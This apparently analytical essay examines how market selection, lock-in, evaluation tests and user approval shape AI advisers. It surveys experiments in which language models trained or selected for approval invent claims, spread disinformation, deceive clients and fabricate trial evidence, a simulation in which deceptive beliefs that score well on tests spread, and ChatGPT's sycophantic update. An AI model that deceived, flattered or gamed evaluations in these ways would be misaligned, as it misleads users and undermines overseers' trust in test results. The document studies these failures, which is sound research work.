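Bennett distinguishes keeping options open from having little that can break. In his model of damage, each part of a system has a 2% chance of failing at each step. A system with three essential parts and no repair has about a 55% chance of lasting ten steps, and one with twelve has about a 9% chance. But if the larger system can repair one part per step, its chance rises to about 79%. People do most of the repairs on AI products (lineages that restore themselves are the exception), so a complicated product usually lasts only while somebody has a reason to maintain it.

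### Why durable systems need less information

Durability also reduces what a system can gain from knowing what is coming. In the earlier example where the wrong form could survive, one form left 5 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, while the other left 1 in a wet year and 3 in a dry year. With wet and dry years equally likely, a perfect cue raised the long-run growth rate from 1.31 to 1.95 bits, a gain of about 0.65 bits.

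Now add a third form that leaves 4 offspring in any year. Without a cue, every member of the lineage should take this form, and the growth rate is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With a perfect cue, the lineage can switch to the wet-year form before wet years, and its growth rate becomes

½ log₂ 5 + ½ log₂ 4 ≈ 2.16 bits.

The cue still carries a full bit of information, but it is now worth only 0.16. If the new form leaves 5 offspring every year, the organism never has a reason to use another, so the cue is worth nothing.

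| How often the cue is right | Value with the two original forms (bits) | With a form that leaves 4 in any year | With a form that leaves 5 in any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.26 | less than 0.01 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0 |

Imperfect cues lose the most value. When the lineage has the form that leaves 4, a cue that is right 75% of the time or less never changes its best strategy. The durable lineage also grows faster with no information, at 2 bits, than a lineage with only the two original forms does with a perfect cue, at 1.95.

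Biologists call using such a generalist form conservative bet-hedging. In *On the fitness of informative cues in complex environments*, Mafessoni, Lachmann and Gokhale (2021) show that it can make cues less valuable when one form suits several conditions. In one of their examples, a season may bring no storms, one or two. A seed that germinates leaves 4 offspring after one storm but only 1 otherwise, and a seed that stays dormant always leaves 2. If one storm has a 50% chance and the other two outcomes 25% each, a perfect forecast carries 1.5 bits but is worth only about 0.42 bits to the seeds, partly because they respond to no storms and two storms in the same way.

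A generalist isn't always available, and it may do worse than a mixture of specialists. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom, 2008) predicts that organisms will diversify into specialists only within a certain range of environmental variation, and that a generalist does better when the environment is more predictable than that.

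Some evidence suggests that real generalists rely less on information. *Niche Breadth and Olfactory Context Shape Informed Passive Dispersal* compared plant-feeding mites that travel on the wind. Mites specialised for wheat mostly stayed on wheat and left readily when placed on plants that suited them less. Generalists left at a high rate from every plant. They may still have been able to tell the plants apart, but the differences mattered less to them because they could do well in more of the places where they might land.

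A long contract can make information less valuable to an AI company, just as a rain forecast has little value to an organism that does equally well in wet and dry years. If customers have paid up front for three years, a forecast of which ones are unhappy is worth much less to the company than if they could cancel tomorrow.

The same reasoning applies to the information an adviser supplies. A customer with six months' wages in the bank gains less from a warning that their employer is in trouble than a customer with no savings does. The sound adviser may have recommended building up those savings. Good advice can therefore make customers more durable, which reduces what they would pay for the next piece of advice.

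### Making oneself needed

A system can persist by withstanding changes in its surroundings, predicting them, or altering its surroundings so that they continue to support it. Wong and colleagues give the example of ancient bacteria that began to release oxygen through photosynthesis. Over time, the gas went from a trace to about a fifth of the atmosphere. Oxygen is highly reactive, so it changed what could persist on Earth. Many organisms, including people, now can't live without it.

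Lock-in is a way of altering the surroundings, because it makes customers less able to leave. It usually begins with switching costs, which are whatever a customer gives up by changing supplier. Suppose the pleasant adviser is worth 80 a year to a customer, the sound adviser is worth 100, and switching takes effort worth 50. A customer who looks two years ahead stays, because the gain of 40 is less than the effort of switching, while one who looks three years ahead would gain 60 and so moves. If most customers look only two years ahead, the pleasant adviser can be worse by up to 25 a year and still keep them.

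Companies know this, so they compete for customers before the lock-in takes effect. In a 2007 survey, the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer point out that this early competition, through introductory offers and price wars, can be fierce. It might even reward useful information for a while, because an adviser that expects to keep its customers for ten years can afford to spend a lot on giving them excellent advice in the first month. It has less reason to keep doing so once they are locked in.

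Lock-in can also affect a whole market. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway if connecting lines use it too. Arthur showed that small chance events can lock an economy into one technology, not necessarily the most efficient one. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he noted that this can happen even if everyone chooses rationally.

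In a hypothetical market, luck can decide which of two advisers wins. Both start with no customers. People arrive in random order, half preferring adviser A by 10 points and half preferring adviser B by 10 points. Each customer an adviser already has makes it worth 1 point more to the next person, perhaps because the adviser learns from customers' questions. Once either adviser is more than ten customers ahead, everyone who arrives afterward chooses it. Reaching that lead takes 121 customers on average, and each adviser is equally likely to get there first.

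If adviser A gives better information, worth 2 extra points to everyone, it still wins only 59% of the time. If its information is worth 8 extra points, it wins 86%. Selection favours the better adviser, but it acts mostly on the first few dozen choices, when people have the least evidence about which adviser is better. Afterwards, the loser would have to improve by more than the winner's lead, which grows with every new customer.

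### What could tie people to an AI adviser

Stored memory is probably the most obvious source of lock-in. An adviser that remembers a customer's income, debts and children's ages can give better advice than a more skilful rival that knows none of this, so keeping that adviser is reasonable. But this advantage comes from what the customer told the adviser, and would exist even if the adviser's forecasts were no better than anyone else's.

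Integrations connect an adviser to other software. If the adviser can pay bills and file tax forms, a customer who leaves has to set all of that up again, whatever the quality of the advice. Default placement works before the customer has made any choice. If an adviser comes with a new phone, most of its customers may never have compared it with another, so their support is weak evidence that it informed them.

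Contracts delay selection. Lo and Zhao estimate that an AI generation lasts three months to a year, so a bank that signs a three-year contract commits its account holders to that choice for three to twelve generations.

People can also lose the ability to manage without advice. Unlike the other ties, this doesn't necessarily bind them to a particular adviser. Someone who has forgotten how to compare mortgages can still switch to a rival, but can't easily stop using advisers. The loss therefore helps every adviser, including those that had no part in causing it.

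The earlier example of checking shows how losing skill could keep a user following bad advice. The user gained 10 from a right answer, lost 30 from a wrong one and gained nothing by ignoring the adviser, so unchecked advice was worth following only if at most 25% of it was wrong. Suppose the user has since lost so much skill that deciding alone loses 6 on average. Unchecked advice is then better than no advice until 40% of it is wrong. Catching a wrong answer also saves 24 instead of 30, because the user still has to decide alone. If the loss of skill also doubles the burden of each check, from 2 to 4, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile rises from 6.7% to 16.7%.

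People who lose skill would probably also find false arguments harder to detect, though learning from other people repaired the damage in the simulation by Collins and colleagues.

### What loosens the ties

Other features of AI make it easier to replace than a railway gauge. Most models take in and produce ordinary text, so a business can often switch from one to another without rebuilding the rest of its software. The business can also connect to several companies' models and send each task to whichever does it best. This lets it compare suppliers directly, which most customers of a single adviser never get to do.

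If a bank changes the model inside its AI financial adviser every six months, the bank is not locked in to any model, but account holders may still be unable to leave the product without losing their records. Frequent model changes are therefore good evidence that businesses are not locked in to a model, but weak evidence that their customers are not locked in to the product.

Stored memory can be portable as well. An adviser's notes about a customer may be only a few pages of text, which another adviser could read in seconds. European data protection law gives people the right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided and to pass it to another company. But regulators' guidance excludes what the company has inferred from that data, so an adviser that has worked out how a customer reacts to losses doesn't have to tell its rivals. Such inferences may be the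 most valuable part of what it has stored.

Falling prices can outweigh a switching cost. Suppose a customer pays 120 a year and a rival offers equally good advice for 12. Switching saves the customer 108 a year, which covers a switching cost of 50 in under six months. Lock-in then lasts only if the old adviser also cuts its price or the customer never looks for alternatives. Distillation has a similar effect when it lets a cheaper rival offer nearly the same advice.

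Weak lock-in helps selection favour useful information only if customers judge advice well, because it lets them act on their judgment. Suppose a sound adviser tells a customer that she can't afford to retire at 60, and a pleasant one tells her that she can. If she can take her records with her and leave in one click, the sound adviser may quickly lose her.

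## Experiments that put language models under selection

Several groups have run simulated markets with language models, setting the payment rule and watching which kinds of answer spread. Accuracy rose sharply in some of these experiments and collapsed in others.

### Two markets for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues built an arithmetic market that ran for 25 rounds at a time. Its 20 agents started with 1,000 units of currency each. In each round, they all tried the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. In one version, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer but could write as much as they liked. In the other, they paid one unit for every token they wrote, with no fine for mistakes. When agents went bankrupt, their prompts were replaced with reworded copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts.

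In the market that fined errors, an agent that was right with probability a gained 500a − 400 units per round on average, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the market that charged for text, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The first agents were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens per answer, so a typical one would go bankrupt in about five rounds in either market.

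The table gives averages over ten runs of each market and of the neutral version, in which the researchers removed two agents at random each round.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding agents with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
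| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

The prompts that spread among agents facing fines included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those that spread among agents paying for tokens included ones like "You are a silent calculator". The model that reworded the prompts had no information about which market it was writing for. Selection was especially strong in the token market, where all the final agents descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs.

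Accuracy also rose in the neutral version, where prompts could not earn an advantage, from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but there were only ten runs, and rewording may have its own bias. A model rewriting the original prompt, which was two short sentences, may tend to add advice about showing the working.

The neutral version is therefore a better baseline than the first round. Accuracy ended 27 points higher with fines than in the neutral version (p = 0.041), and 57 points lower with token charges (p = 0.005). Selection can account for both differences, but not for the whole rise from 37% to 94%. The agents that faced fines also wrote more by the end, but not significantly more than the neutral agents, so that change could come from rewording alone.

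### Why accuracy fell when nobody priced it

In the token market, wrong answers earned as much as right ones. Accuracy fell because it depended on a trait that the market did reward. Correlated traits share a cause, so they change together under selection even if only one is rewarded. In 1983, Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold worked out how biologists can measure selection on such traits.

Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens per answer and accuracy was 0.82, so differences in length accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral version (0.78), so selection didn't create it. It arose because Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode. The model could then do a long multiplication step by step only by writing the steps in its answer, and an agent whose prompt forbade this had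 to guess.

Suppose half the agents write 300 tokens and get 60% of answers right, and the other half write 100 tokens and get 10% right. Average accuracy is 35%. If the charge gives the terse agents a growth factor of 1.5 and the others 0.5, terse agents make up three-quarters of the next generation and average accuracy falls to 22.5%. Price's equation attributes this fall to the negative covariance between accuracy and fitness, which arises even though no payment depended on accuracy.

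The link between answer length and accuracy could easily break. If every agent had a calculator, a very short answer could also be right, and the same charge would probably select for terse, accurate agents. So whether a payment rule is harmful may depend on the model.

A trait that selection doesn't reward may also drift. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) bred tiny language models that each wrote a program for training their own offspring. When selection acted on only part of this program, that part adapted and the rest drifted.

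Whether selection favours useful AI advisers depends on what usually accompanies the trait that keeps customers. The link can be favourable, as on the French site Compar:IA, where models that won more votes also tended to be more capable.

### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded approval directly. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty audience members with short biographies, who chose between two versions of each message. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

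Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misleading content. The last column of the table gives the share it flagged before and after training.

| Task | Reported gain | Reported harm | Share of messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation | 5.70% to 6.97% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% |

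The gains are percentage points above an even split, so the trained seller won about 56% of its contests against its untrained version. In the first two rows, the gain and the harm come from different models or training methods. This can understate the harm, since the model that gained 4.9 points in the elections produced 26.2% more disinformation, not the 22.3% in the table.

The increase in deceptive marketing is weak evidence because it amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024. In two of its three checks, GPT-4o flagged the trained and untrained models at the same rate. The social media result is much stronger evidence, because the number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 and hardly varied between checks. However, "disinformation" here means only numbers that weren't in the source, such as a post that gave 80 deaths when the article reported at least 78. The check would have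 missed a false claim without a number.

Rewarding approval didn't always reduce accuracy. When El and Zou trained Llama to write social media posts, engagement rose and the share of posts containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. They repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of by biography. On average, deceptive marketing still rose by 18%, but election disinformation didn't change, and the rise in social media disinformation shrank from 71% to 9%. How rewarding approval affects accuracy seems to depend on what the audience likes.

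The simulated audience predicted people's choices in the one task where El and Zou tested it. People preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, and the simulated customers had preferred them 55.9% of the time. But these people only read the descriptions and never received a product, so they couldn't find out whether a watch case was really silicone, as one of the trained model's pitches claimed.

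### Adding a penalty for falsehood

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when misleading people carries a penalty. Their models played prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court, and another language model played the juror. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence fairly easy to identify.

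At first, the prosecutors earned a substantial reward only for raising the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. With jurors who began at a 10% belief in guilt, the prosecutors went from about one invented claim per case to more than six. Honest techniques such as logical argument also tended to persuade the juror, but the reward didn't depend on whether a technique was honest.

The researchers then subtracted points for each kind of misleading or coercive tactic that a judge model detected. The penalty cut the average number of such tactics by 55% to 57%, although it reduced coercion more than distortion. The prosecutors were also less persuasive than those without the penalty.

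In another version, Wei and colleagues trained the models to recognise invented evidence. The models became almost perfect at this but misled the juror about as often as before. In the terms used for the biological theorem, they had gained own-use information but had no greater incentive to supply it.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their own strategies. Two agents competed for a contract in each of 50 invented scenarios, and GPT-4o played the client. In one scenario, the client wants a website for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but must charge $6,500. Neither can truthfully promise to meet both limits. The client sees only what the bidders say and never finds out how the job went.

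After a five-round session, an agent reviewed its results and rewrote its instructions once. The experiment had no population from which unsuccessful agents disappeared. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common, but a single revision by one bidder can't establish that deception is stable in this sense.

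Without permission to deceive, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before they revised anything, and in 90% to 98% afterwards. Their win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. Since nearly all sessions already contained false claims before the revision, most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from learning which promises the client cared about. However, false claims did make up a larger share of each model's statements after the revision.

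Agents guided to win without lying competed well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest under this guidance. The instructions that agents wrote under it were less successful in nine unfamiliar scenarios, where Qwen won 67% of the time. Qwen and Gemini won every time with instructions they had written under guidance to deceive. Qwen's honest instructions still won far more often than agents did before any revision, when they won 11% to 22% of the time.

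But by the paper's count, the "honest" Gemini and Kimi agents made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents with no moral guidance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether a truthful bidder could compete.

The advantage of lying may be modest in other settings. In 3,270 simulated negotiations from *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for language agents, the side that lied more tended to get a larger share of the deal. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between how much the two sides lied was associated with a gain of about two percentage points in that share.

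### When misled customers can complain

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out reputation over the long term. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a simulated shopping platform with products from real catalogues. Language models wrote the product listings and were told to be honest, but under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false. Other language models, acting as buyers, preferred listings with invented features at least 80% of the time.

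The platform couldn't check the products, but it received complaints, some of them mistaken. It ignored complaints up to roughly the rate an honest seller would get. Above that rate, it lowered the seller's rating, which reduced later sales. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule but lost 4% to 11% under other penalties.

Lower ratings alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They invented far fewer features only when a drop in rating also triggered a note asking them to reconsider their actions. Yang and colleagues treat this as a problem of motivating the agents, but selection could work without motivation. If owners copied the instructions of the merchants that sold the most, complaints would change the mix of merchants even if no merchant understood why it was losing sales, just as the arithmetic agents didn't know about the fines.

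The method depends on misled customers complaining more often than satisfied ones. Suppose 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake and the platform tolerates a complaint rate of 7.5%. If half of all misled customers complain, a seller can mislead about 6% of its customers without a penalty. If only a tenth of misled customers complain, the seller can mislead half of its customers. Most justified complaints about pension advice would come too late to affect the adviser's rating.

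### Tests as a selecting environment

An AI company's own tests can also select among models, because the company is more likely to build on a model that scores well. Eicher (2026) simulated this over many generations in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. The "models" in the simulation are just collections of beliefs. Each belief has a true value, which is the good or harm it does in the world, and an alignment signal, which is how good it looks on a test.

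A model's fitness F is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions bring out, weighted toward those they bring out most strongly. Its chance of being chosen as a parent is proportional to exp(βF), where β is the strength of selection. If β is 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen. True value has no direct effect on reproduction.

Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it is harmful but looks good on the test. When signal and value follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

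1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

The deceptive share is 25% if the test is uncorrelated with true value (ρ = 0), about 10% if ρ is 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect. Selection then removes beliefs that look bad. In the simulations with ρ = 0, it removed them whether or not they were harmful, so the deceptive share rose to about 35%.

A later version used beneficial, deceptive and neutral beliefs. The beneficial and deceptive beliefs looked equally good on average, while the neutral ones looked worse. Under selection, the neutral beliefs mostly disappeared, and the deceptive ones spread along with the beneficial ones. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the beliefs available at the start, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% at the end. This comparison somewhat overstates the increase, because the final figure also counts harmful beliefs from the other two groups.

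Eicher then let new beliefs enter by mutation. Under strong selection, this raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value remained slightly negative. A developer who saw only the scores would have thought the models were getting much better.

Adding test questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs didn't help by itself, and average true value fell. Making the signal follow true value more closely over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, while scores stayed about the same. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary.

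The more useful of the two changes is also harder to make in practice. Eicher could improve the test in the simulation by raising a number, but a real developer would have to find out which answers had helped people.

### What explains the opposite results

| Experiment | What varied | What carried over | What earned the reward | Did the reward depend on truth? | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
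| Pilgrim and colleagues, fines | System prompts | Reworded prompts | Right answers | Yes | Rose from 37% to 94% |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, token charge | System prompts | Reworded prompts | Short answers | No | Fell from 37% to 10% |
| El and Zou | Messages | Changes to the weights | An audience's choice | No | Usually fell slightly, but rose in one case |
| Wei and colleagues, no penalty | Arguments | Changes to the weights | A change in belief | No | Invented claims rose from about one to over six per case |
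| Ying and colleagues | Instructions | One agent's revised instructions | A client's choice | No | False claims were common and became denser |
| Eicher | Sets of beliefs | Copied beliefs | A test score | Only as far as the test reflected true value | Harmful beliefs that looked good spread |

Pilgrim and colleagues copied prompts in the same way in both markets and got opposite outcomes, so the method of inheritance doesn't explain why the results differ. Neither does the agents' knowledge of the rules, since the arithmetic agents knew nothing about the rules in either market.

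The experiments differed mainly in whether a false answer earned less than a true one. Accuracy rose in those where it did. In the others, the result depended on how accuracy was linked to whatever earned the reward. The link was strong in the token market, so accuracy collapsed. It was weaker and less consistent for audience approval, which fits the small and sometimes favourable changes that El and Zou found.

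Most real markets put some price on both accuracy and computing power. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing such a mixture, and their results allow a rough prediction of which agents would do better. The final agents in the market with fines wrote 443 tokens per answer and were wrong 6% of the time, while those in the token market wrote 160 tokens and were wrong 90% of the time. If a market charged one unit per token and fined each error F units, the agents from the market with fines would lose an average of 443 + 0.06F units per answer, and those from the token market 160 + 0.9F. The more accurate agents would therefore do better if F were above about 337. Both groups would need more than 100 units per answer to survive, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

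With a fine of 500, the market would have to catch about two-thirds of errors to favour the careful agents. If tokens cost a tenth as much, it would have to catch only about 7%. Cheaper computing could help selection favour accuracy even if people checked no more answers than they do now, as long as they checked some.

### From simulated markets to real ones

The program that issued the fines already had every right answer. This is a fair model of selling code to a buyer with good tests, but a poor model of selling financial advice. The token market is more like an arrangement in which a company pays for each answer its support chatbot gives but never reads the answers.

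The simulated judges seem fairly realistic when they choose. Besides the test with product descriptions, Ying and colleagues compared GPT-4o's choices as a client with those of human experts in 50 sessions, and the model and the experts agreed 96% of the time. People who had only the bidders' statements would apparently have chosen much the same way. But these experiments leave out what happens after the choice. A real client whose website is a week late can refuse to pay, hire someone else next time and warn others. If enough clients did this, selection against false promises would be stronger than in the simulation.

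The experiments also speed up selection and simplify inheritance. In the token market, about two of the 20 agents went bankrupt in each round, whereas a developer may keep a model family for years. In Dalla Riva's terms, training a single model on approval is development rather than selection between lineages. It would contribute to selection if developers then kept the models that audiences liked best. Methods also spread between laboratories, which none of these simulations includes, so a technique that makes answers more persuasive or more accurate could reach rival lineages without any dying out.

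Real developers and the companies that supply them can also refuse to train a model for a particular purpose. When El and Zou tried to repeat their experiments on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's training service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed them to train the model to sell products and attract engagement on social media.

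## What user approval and return visits select for in deployed chatbots

ChatGPT's users help select its versions, much as the simulated audiences selected messages. Before a release, OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users to see which answers they prefer and how they use the product. In April 2025, OpenAI used this process to pick a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

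OpenAI described that version as sycophantic. Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with users, flatter them or approve of what they do, even when they are wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that a sycophantic model pursues human approval by making its answers look preferable instead of improving them.

### How flattery won the test

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the sycophantic ChatGPT update. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers on whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which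 had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in how much user ratings count can have a large effect on a chatbot's training. In an invented example, the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. The candid answer scores higher overall if the ratings carry less than a third of the total weight, but above a third the flattering answer scores higher, and training then moves the model towards flattery.

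*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers built many versions of a ChatGPT update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

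The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in exaggerated language. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers had doubts, but it had no release test for sycophancy that could have supported those doubts. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

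OpenAI finished releasing HH, a new version of its chatbot, on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. When a user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce flattery, and on Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version.

The test and the public reaction may have differed because one user can't easily tell from their own conversations that praise is empty. If a chatbot calls a business plan brilliant, the plan's author learns something only if the chatbot would have criticised a bad plan. People who compare their conversations in public can see that the chatbot calls everyone's plan brilliant. Alternatively, most users may still have liked HH, and those who complained may have been unusual.

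The earlier version, GG, had come out in late March, and it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Its sycophancy survived because it was correlated with them, much as accuracy disappeared in the token market because it was correlated with long answers.

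### The model that users wanted back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users felt they had lost a friend. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that they organised under the hashtag #Keep4o and praised the old model's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. Within days, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying customers.

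In a later announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. So usefulness may have contributed to its survival, along with attachment.

The same announcement set 13 February 2026 for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may be several times higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's daily users in the hundreds of millions. The percentage also understates demand, because it includes people on free accounts, who had no access to GPT-4o after August.

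Users again campaigned to keep GPT-4o. In a 2026 press release, the #keep4o movement called the decision to retire the model a "calculated breach of trust". According to the petition *OpenAI should not discontinue ChatGPT model 4o*, many people subscribed only for this model and relied on it to cope with anxiety and isolation. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company retired it from ChatGPT. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, and some users tried to build their own versions that way.

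OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's fans directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in which users can choose a friendly style and adjust the warmth. Although the product no longer uses GPT-4o, it has kept a version of the manner that people had campaigned for.

| Step | Who selected | What counted | What it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | An algorithm, using signals OpenAI chose | Correctness, safety, users' thumbs and other signals | More agreeable answers |
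| Shortlist | OpenAI's engineers | Scores for intelligence and safety | A handful of capable versions |
| A/B test | A small number of users | Preferred answers and daily return | HH |
| Release | OpenAI's decision-makers | Users' reactions, over testers' doubts | HH |
| Rollback | OpenAI, after public complaints | Less flattery, without losing technical skill | GG |
| Return in August 2025 | Paying users, through protest | Warmth and familiar ways of working | GPT-4o |
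| Retirement in 2026 | OpenAI | The share of users still choosing the model | Successors with adjustable warmth |

OpenAI tested whether the models' answers were correct, but neither its own accounts nor the newspaper's describe a test of whether users later made better decisions.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in 11 AI models and then tested its effects on people. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

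To measure sycophancy, the researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

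In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half used a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable, and the others used one that disapproved of it. The table shows how the first group's average ratings differed from the second's.

| What participants rated | Difference with the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
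| Being in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | 9% higher |
| Trust in its ability | 8% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

The effects on judgment were larger in two experiments where people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who read disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read sycophantic advice. In one experiment, participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced both groups equally.

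Users who return because they feel vindicated could have a large effect on which chatbots last. If one chatbot keeps 92% of its users each month and another keeps 90%, the first will have kept about 1.7 times as large a share of its original users after two years. But these experiments measured what people said they would do. OpenAI's A/B test tracked actual return visits, though the public accounts don't give the size of the difference.

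A bigger problem is that the comparison chatbot was told to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, which few people would want from an adviser. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the difference came from liking praise and how much from disliking condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

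### Comparisons with a neutral chatbot

In later experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o. One was sycophantic, one challenged the user, and one was neutral, offering several perspectives without taking sides. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

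People who picked this chatbot often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. So even if people can recognise useful advice, they may choose a chatbot for other reasons.

The researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems. Those with the sycophantic version became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

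Several expected harms didn't appear. People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as those with the neutral one, and they were no less humble about their own opinions. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral one did, or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the disapproving chatbot. However, the two studies measured different things, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

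Warning people about sycophancy doesn't protect them much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 2,610 people a sycophantic chatbot, some with a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot and their interest in using it again, but didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. So although such labels do almost nothing for the people who read them, they might weaken selection for sycophancy a little by making users less likely to return.

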